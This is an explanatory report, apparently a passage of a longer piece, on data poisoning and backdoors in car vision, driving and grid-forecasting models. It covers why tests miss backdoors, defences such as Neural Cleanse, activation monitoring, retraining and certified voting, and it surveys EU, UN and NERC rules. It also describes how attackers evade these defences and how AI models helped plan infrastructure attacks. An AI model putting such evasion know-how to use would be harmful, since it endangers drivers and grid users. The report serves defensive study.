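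Companies could make the record of incidents more informative by keeping the exact model and its training data after any unexplained failure. They would also need to report such failures without first proving an attack. CERT Polska drew this lesson from the heating plant, and The Record notes that the European Union's main cyber security law requires less.

### Whether AI makes poisoning cheaper

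Attackers already use AI to break into industrial systems, in cases where AI itself is not the target. The NSA and its partners warn in their August 2026 advisory that AI-generated scripts are "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to attack controllers.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intruder who used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI against a water utility in Mexico. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the models did most of the technical work in the wider campaign, but the intruder failed to get from the utility's business network into its operational technology.

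Tests by the security company Frenos suggest that planning such attacks is also getting easier. The 90% rate in Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* applies only to the best three of the ten models. The strongest freely downloadable model produced a workable plan in 36.2% of attempts. Frenos gave the models information about simulated sites, and some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have.

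AI could help with poisoning too, by producing convincing false examples or running the experiments needed to choose them. But it cannot make a company retrain its model sooner. Suppose a direct intrusion takes 20 weeks of work, while poisoning takes 40 weeks of work and then a 26-week wait for the next release, or 66 weeks in total. If AI halves the work, the intrusion takes 10 weeks and the poisoning 46, so poisoning goes from taking 3.3 times as long as intrusion to 4.6 times as long.

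The Mexican case suggests one exception. An intruder who cannot get beyond the business network may be unable to control any machinery but able to reach the records that a forecasting model learns from. If AI makes business networks easy to enter while utilities get better at isolating their controls, more attackers will be in that position, and poisoning may be their most useful remaining option.

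## Would testing and safeguards catch a poisoned model?

Ordinary testing would probably catch poisoning that makes a model worse overall, but miss a well-made backdoor. Developers can also check the training data, search the finished model for a trigger, retrain the model or limit what it can do. Each of these defences has worked in some experiments and failed in others, and few laws yet require a carmaker or grid operator to use them.

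### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a developer tests a sign classifier on $n$ randomly chosen images and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after the test:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 images without a mistake, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. But this applies only to images like those in the test. If $q$ is the share of images that contain a trigger, $e$ is the error rate on all other images and $a$ is the attack success rate, the overall error rate is

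$$(1-q)\,e+q\,a$$

When no test image contains the trigger, $q$ is zero and the test result is the same whether $a$ is 1% or 100%. On the road, the attacker chooses $q$, because once someone has marked a stop sign, every picture of that sign may contain the trigger.

If only one image in a million happens to contain the trigger, a test of 3,000 images has a 0.3% chance of including one. Even if the test did include one and the model failed on it, the developer would probably take that single failure for an ordinary mistake.

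In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained two agents to cross a simple game world without stepping in lava. One agent had a backdoor that made it walk into the lava when certain squares formed a cross. Over 1,000 rounds without the cross, both agents scored about 95%.

A backdoored model can score higher than a clean one if the test images come from the same archive as the training images. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show stop signs with the attacker's mark, falsely labelled "speed limit". The backdoored model's output matches those labels and a clean model's doesn't, so if both are equally accurate on the other 9,900 images, the backdoored model scores one percentage point higher. A developer can avoid this by collecting and labelling the test images separately.

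Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A ten-by-ten square of black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{30}$. Many similar patterns might activate the same backdoor, which would shorten the search, but a trigger can also be a colour, an object or a manoeuvre by another vehicle.

### Checking the data before training

A developer can record each file's digital fingerprint and source when it arrives, and the name of anyone who later changes it. If an intruder alters the file, its fingerprint will no longer match the record.

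These records do not reveal poison that was already in the file. If an attacker stages a scene on the road, the recording is genuine and its fingerprint will always match. The records are more useful once someone finds a corrupted example, because the developer can then remove everything else from the same source.

Checking labels by hand can work well on a small dataset. In the lane-detection experiment by Han and colleagues, 20 of 3,626 images had false lane lines. A reviewer who checked 500 images at random would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. If 250 of ten million images had false labels, a reviewer who checked 500 would have a 1.2% chance. Checking labels can't detect clean-label poisoning at all, because the poisoned images are labeled correctly.

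Software can check every example by looking for outliers, such as inputs far from all others with the same label. Steinhardt and colleagues found that an idealised filter of this kind protected a digit classifier well. But in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three researchers defeated more realistic filters by placing poisoned examples close to one another, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% despite the checks.

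A stricter filter catches more poison but also removes more genuine data. A carmaker needs its rare examples, such as damaged signs and unusual roadworks, because its cars handle those situations worst.

### Searching the finished model

A developer who receives a model from a supplier may have no training data to check, but can still try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to a chosen class $t$. It solves

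$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(\theta;\,(1-m)\circ x+m\circ\Delta,\;t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $\Delta$ is a pattern, $m$ is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, and $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model gives the answer $t$, and the last term keeps the mask small. The model's parameters $\theta$ do not change.

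For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. Making a clean model classify any sign as a speed limit sign would normally take a large change to the image. If a small patch is enough for one class and not for the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor. In its original tests, Neural Cleanse found backdoors in models that recognised digits, faces and German traffic signs.

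The method assumes that the trigger is small, so it is poorly suited to one like Jiang and colleagues' camera filter, which changes the colour of the whole image. It also works only if the target is one of the model's classes. Yao and colleagues put a backdoor for the US stop sign in a model that recognises German signs, so a search through that model's classes could not have found the target. A lane detector or planner outputs positions or paths, so it has no classes to search.

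Other defences work while the model is in use. One method removes unusual features from each image before the model receives it. Vyas and colleagues tested it on the video game Breakout, where it removed a white square in a corner of the screen but not a trigger made of one missing tile, because missing tiles are normal in that game. The method also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

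They had more success monitoring the network's activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce for each input. In the lava game, they recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 rounds without a trigger and trained simple programs to recognise unusual activity. The programs detected up to 92% of rounds with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of normal ones. The defender didn't need to know the trigger or retrain the agent.

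False alarms would be a bigger problem on the road. If one trip in 100,000 contained a trigger and the programs performed as well as they did in the game, the cars would raise about 3,000 false alarms for every real one. This might be acceptable if the car only slowed down briefly, but not if it stopped or called a remote worker each time.

An attacker can also try to make the activations look normal. In the attack by Yao and colleagues, the early layers gave a marked sign almost the same features as a real stop sign. The later layers would therefore represent it as a stop sign, so a monitor would have to examine earlier layers or compare the features with the image itself. An attacker who controls training can also penalise the model whenever its activations reveal the trigger, but someone who supplies only data has less control.

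### Retraining a suspect model

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor if the new data is clean, but the developer may not know which data to trust. A cheaper option is to continue training the existing model on a small trusted set. Each step changes the parameters by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on the trusted examples and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A well-made backdoor barely affects this loss, so the gradient $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}$ gives the model little reason to unlearn it. This helps to explain why the backdoors of Wu and colleagues and of Liao and colleagues mostly survived retraining on clean data.

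Retraining works better once the developer has reconstructed the trigger. The developer adds the trigger to trusted images and trains the model on them with their correct labels. A stop sign with the trigger is still labeled "stop sign", so the backdoor causes a large loss and training weakens it. But if the reconstruction is wrong, the model may learn to ignore a harmless pattern and keep the real backdoor.

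The best method also depends on the attack. Hapuarachchi and colleagues' colour changes countered general damage, not a backdoor. Wu and colleagues' most successful repair worked on German signs but hardly at all on Belgian ones, so a developer who tested it only on German signs would greatly overestimate how well it works.

### Limits on what the model can do

Developers can also reduce the harm without finding the poison. They can reject any command outside a safe range, or switch to a simple conventional program when the model behaves unexpectedly. The dispatch method LOOP-LC, for example, still stayed within the grid's limits after poisoning, and one of *BADControl*'s defences kept a cruise controller from greatly amplifying speed changes.

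A utility could similarly keep a learned load forecast close to a simple backup, such as demand on the last similar day. If $\hat{y}$ is the learned forecast, $r$ the backup, $y$ the actual demand and $b$ the greatest permitted difference between the two forecasts, then

$$|\hat{y}-y|\le|\hat{y}-r|+|r-y|\le b+|r-y|$$

In the invented grid of 50,000 megawatts, the forecast could be up to 1,400 megawatts too low before the loss of a 1,100-megawatt plant would cause a shortage. If the backup is accurate to within 800 megawatts, the utility can set $b$ at 600 megawatts and stay within the 1,400-megawatt margin whatever the poisoned model predicts.

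The backup will be least accurate in unusual weather, when the utility most needs the learned model. If the utility relaxes the limit in such weather, a backdoor that acts only in extreme heat can distort the model's output more. The backup also has to use data that the attacker cannot alter.

An attacker can still do harm without exceeding the limits. LOOP-LC's poisoned dispatch was safe but too expensive. Limits on speed and steering would not stop a car from driving through a stop sign at 30 km/h.

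### A guarantee from voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proves that, under one training method, a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change the answer, however the attacker chooses them. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and classifies each new image by a vote among the models.

Each example's content determines which part it goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. Adding a false example therefore changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

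Suppose 1,000 models vote on a sign. "Stop" gets 620 votes, "speed limit" gets 300, and other signs get 80. The attacker does the most damage by changing votes from "stop" to "speed limit", since each change narrows the gap by two. After $\rho$ changes, "stop" has $620-\rho$ votes and "speed limit" has $300+\rho$. If each false example changes one vote, "stop" still wins by 461 to 459 with 159 false examples, but 160 produce a tie at 460.

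The system breaks ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed list. If that class is "stop", 160 inserted examples cannot change the answer, and otherwise the limit is 159. In general, the vote can tolerate

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

inserted examples. Here $n_1$ is the winner's number of votes, $n_2$ is the strongest rival's, and $t$ is 1 if that rival would win a tie and 0 if not. The brackets mean rounding down.

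A developer can use this result without knowing which examples are false. If models trained on a possibly poisoned dataset vote 620 to 300, removing any 159 examples would leave the answer unchanged. So if the attacker inserted no more than 159, the developer can be sure the clean data would have given the same answer.

The guarantee also covers deleted examples. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it is equivalent to deleting one example and inserting another, possibly in a different part of the training data. The vote here can therefore tolerate only about 80 altered images.

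According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger does not already fool a clean model. A sticker that already fools clean models would still work.

### What the guarantee costs

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, so it makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs and German traffic signs. The last column of the table shows how many examples could be inserted or deleted with correct answers still guaranteed for half of the test images.

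| Task | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Examples tolerated for half of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 44.52% | None: under half were correct |
| German signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

The German dataset has 39,209 training images covering 43 types of sign. When these were split among 50 models, each model learned from about 18 images per type, and the models' combined vote was 89.20% accurate. Hapuarachchi and colleagues' model, trained on the whole of a German sign dataset, was 99.90% accurate. Splitting the images among 1,000 models would leave each with about 39 images, fewer than one per type of sign.

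Even a guarantee against 20 poisoned examples is weak, because 20 is only 0.05% of the dataset. Poisoning 5%, as several of the sign experiments did, would take about 1,960 images. Using more models can raise the number of poisoned examples tolerated, but only if each model still has enough data to learn from, and that number can never exceed half the number of models.

This defence loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change labels but not images. The developer can then learn general features from all the images, without using their labels, and train each voting model on the labels in its own part of the data. With 400 models, this version recognised 95.80% of the German signs and tolerated 176 false labels for half of the test images. A carmaker that worries mainly about dishonest labellers could therefore get useful protection without losing much accuracy. The guarantee would not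 cover someone who altered the images, because every model would use the features learned from them.

Researchers have since improved the original method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets a stronger guarantee by dividing the data more finely and using each part in several models. How much further such methods could improve is the subject of *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022). If a model needs at least $n$ clean examples to get an answer right, and the training set has $N$, the conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than roughly

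$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. If this is true, voting is already close to the best possible defence, provided the voting models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples.

The formula also suggests that a system that uses voting may tolerate more poisoned examples as its clean dataset grows. Larger clean datasets gave the language models in Souly and colleagues' experiments little protection, but those models did not use voting.

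A carmaker with 39 million sign images could train 1,000 models, each on as many images as the whole German dataset contains. However, each car would have to run all 1,000 models on every image, or run fewer and accept a weaker guarantee. If all the models started from the same pre-trained model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

Staged road scenes are another problem because one object beside a busy road might appear in 500 recordings, and dividing the recordings by their content could spread those 500 across hundreds of models. The carmaker could instead put all recordings from one place into the same part of the training data. The guarantee would then hold up to a certain number of poisoned places rather than images, which is closer to what an attacker on the street can control.

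For load forecasts, a utility could use the median, or middle, forecast instead of a vote. If it trains seven models on separate records and an attacker corrupts three, the median still lies between the lowest and highest of the four uncorrupted forecasts. If the utility used an average, one extreme forecast could move the result as far as the attacker likes. But historical demand data is scarce, and the one-seventh used to train a given model may not include a severe heat wave.

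### What European and UN rules require for cars

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning, requiring high-risk AI systems to include measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. Article 10 sets requirements for managing training data, including attention to its origin. Neither article prescribes a particular test or a minimum detection rate.

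These requirements do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in electricity supply, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

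Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to most cars, because the EU approves each type of vehicle under separate laws. The AI Act only requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components.

Carmakers must already follow *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) in countries that apply it. The regulation comes from UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts negotiations on international vehicle rules. It requires a manufacturer to run a certified system for managing cyber security from development until the last vehicle of a type leaves the road. The manufacturer must assess the risks exhaustively, manage those from suppliers, and monitor vehicles for attacks.

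The regulation defines cyber security as protecting vehicles from threats to their electrical or electronic components. Its annex lists threats such as insider attacks on the manufacturer's servers and tampering with software updates, but not training data poisoning. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant threats, so an authority could reasonably expect those that use learned models to consider poisoning.

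Whether anyone tests for poisoning depends largely on the manufacturer. The approval authority checks documents and tests a sample of the security measures the manufacturer has described, focusing on the risks the manufacturer has rated as high. If the manufacturer has left poisoning out or rated it as low, the authority's tests may not cover it. However, the authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done an exhaustive risk assessment.

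The UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation specifically for automated driving on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not in force yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30 gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

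Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the regulation requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. To show this, the manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, reports that the regulation relies more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

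That approach could help detect backdoors, because an authority could ask how the manufacturer knows its training data is sound, which a fixed driving test would not reveal. But the published summaries do not list a separate requirement for training data. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) emphasises common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. Without a specific requirement, scrutiny of training data would depend largely on what each authority asks.

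The forum also approved a parallel set of rules for countries, such as the United States, that do not approve vehicles in advance as Europe does. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then decides whether to adopt all or part of these rules into its own law. The UN vote alone therefore does not create a duty for American carmakers.

### Guidance on AI in vehicles

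In 2025, Germany and the UK proposed a UN expert group on AI in vehicles because approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI systems, according to the summary of their proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. In April 2026, the group matched 23 risks, including data poisoning, to existing standards, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In a separate paper, also in GlobalAutoRegs, the group noted that current rules might need evaluation to address AI-specific testing.

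GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a draft reference document from May that lists poisoning as a data management risk and gives examples of how to handle each risk. The document would help authorities know what to ask, but it is guidance, and the AI informal group has not finished it. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* says the group has asked for time until June 2027. In September, the group was still working on what GlobalAutoRegs calls a "refreshed approach" to the draft.

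The catalogue includes ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. It covers training data more thoroughly than Regulation 155, from deciding what data a model needs to checking and maintaining the dataset. However, it mainly addresses safety failures rather than deliberate attacks, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A company could start with the standard's data checks, but would also have to consider attackers trying to evade them.

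### Grid security standards

NERC writes and enforces mandatory cyber security standards for North America's high-voltage grid. The standards require utilities to control access to important computers, monitor their networks, record changes to software and manage risks from vendors. These measures would make it harder for an intruder to reach a model running in a control room.

The standards mainly protect computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A model that controlled voltage would probably be covered, but a next-day forecast and the archive it learns from probably would not, unless they shared a protected system. A utility could therefore comply fully and still train its load forecast on records with much weaker protection.

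The rules on vendors have a similar gap. For certain systems, utilities must verify the source and integrity of software before they install it. This check can show that a model is the one the vendor released, but not that the vendor trained it on clean data.

In the EU, Article 15 would apply from December 2027 to a learned model that serves as a safety component in electricity supply. A forecast that a utility used only to buy power might not count as a safety component, although operators could still depend on it when scheduling generation.

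| Rule | Does it cover training data? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems; most cars only indirectly | Duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Only through the general duty to assess risks | In force |
| UN regulation on automated driving | No separate duty in the published summaries | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
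| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, mainly for safety | Voluntary |
| NERC's cyber security standards | No; they cover computer systems and networks | Mandatory |
| CISA's guidance | Yes, including poisoning | Voluntary |

### A blind trial of a company's checks

A carmaker or utility could test its defences by asking outside engineers to hide backdoors in some of its models. The engineers might train 20 copies of a model and poison the data for ten of them through routes a real attacker could use. The company's safety team would receive all 20 models and their training data, apply its usual checks, and report which models it thought were poisoned.

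The clean models are needed because a team could catch every backdoor by rejecting every model. If the team knew that ten models had backdoors, its chance of picking exactly those ten by guessing would be one in 184,756. By the same reasoning as in the accuracy test, finding all ten would show with 95% confidence only that the team catches more than 74% of backdoors like these.

The engineers should include kinds of trigger that the team has not seen, because a check that works on one dataset or trigger can fail on another. Gupta and Passerone propose a common framework of datasets, measures and test procedures for car vision systems, which would let authorities compare manufacturers, but they leave building it to future research. In the meantime, an authority could ask for the results of a blind trial as part of a self-driving car's safety case.
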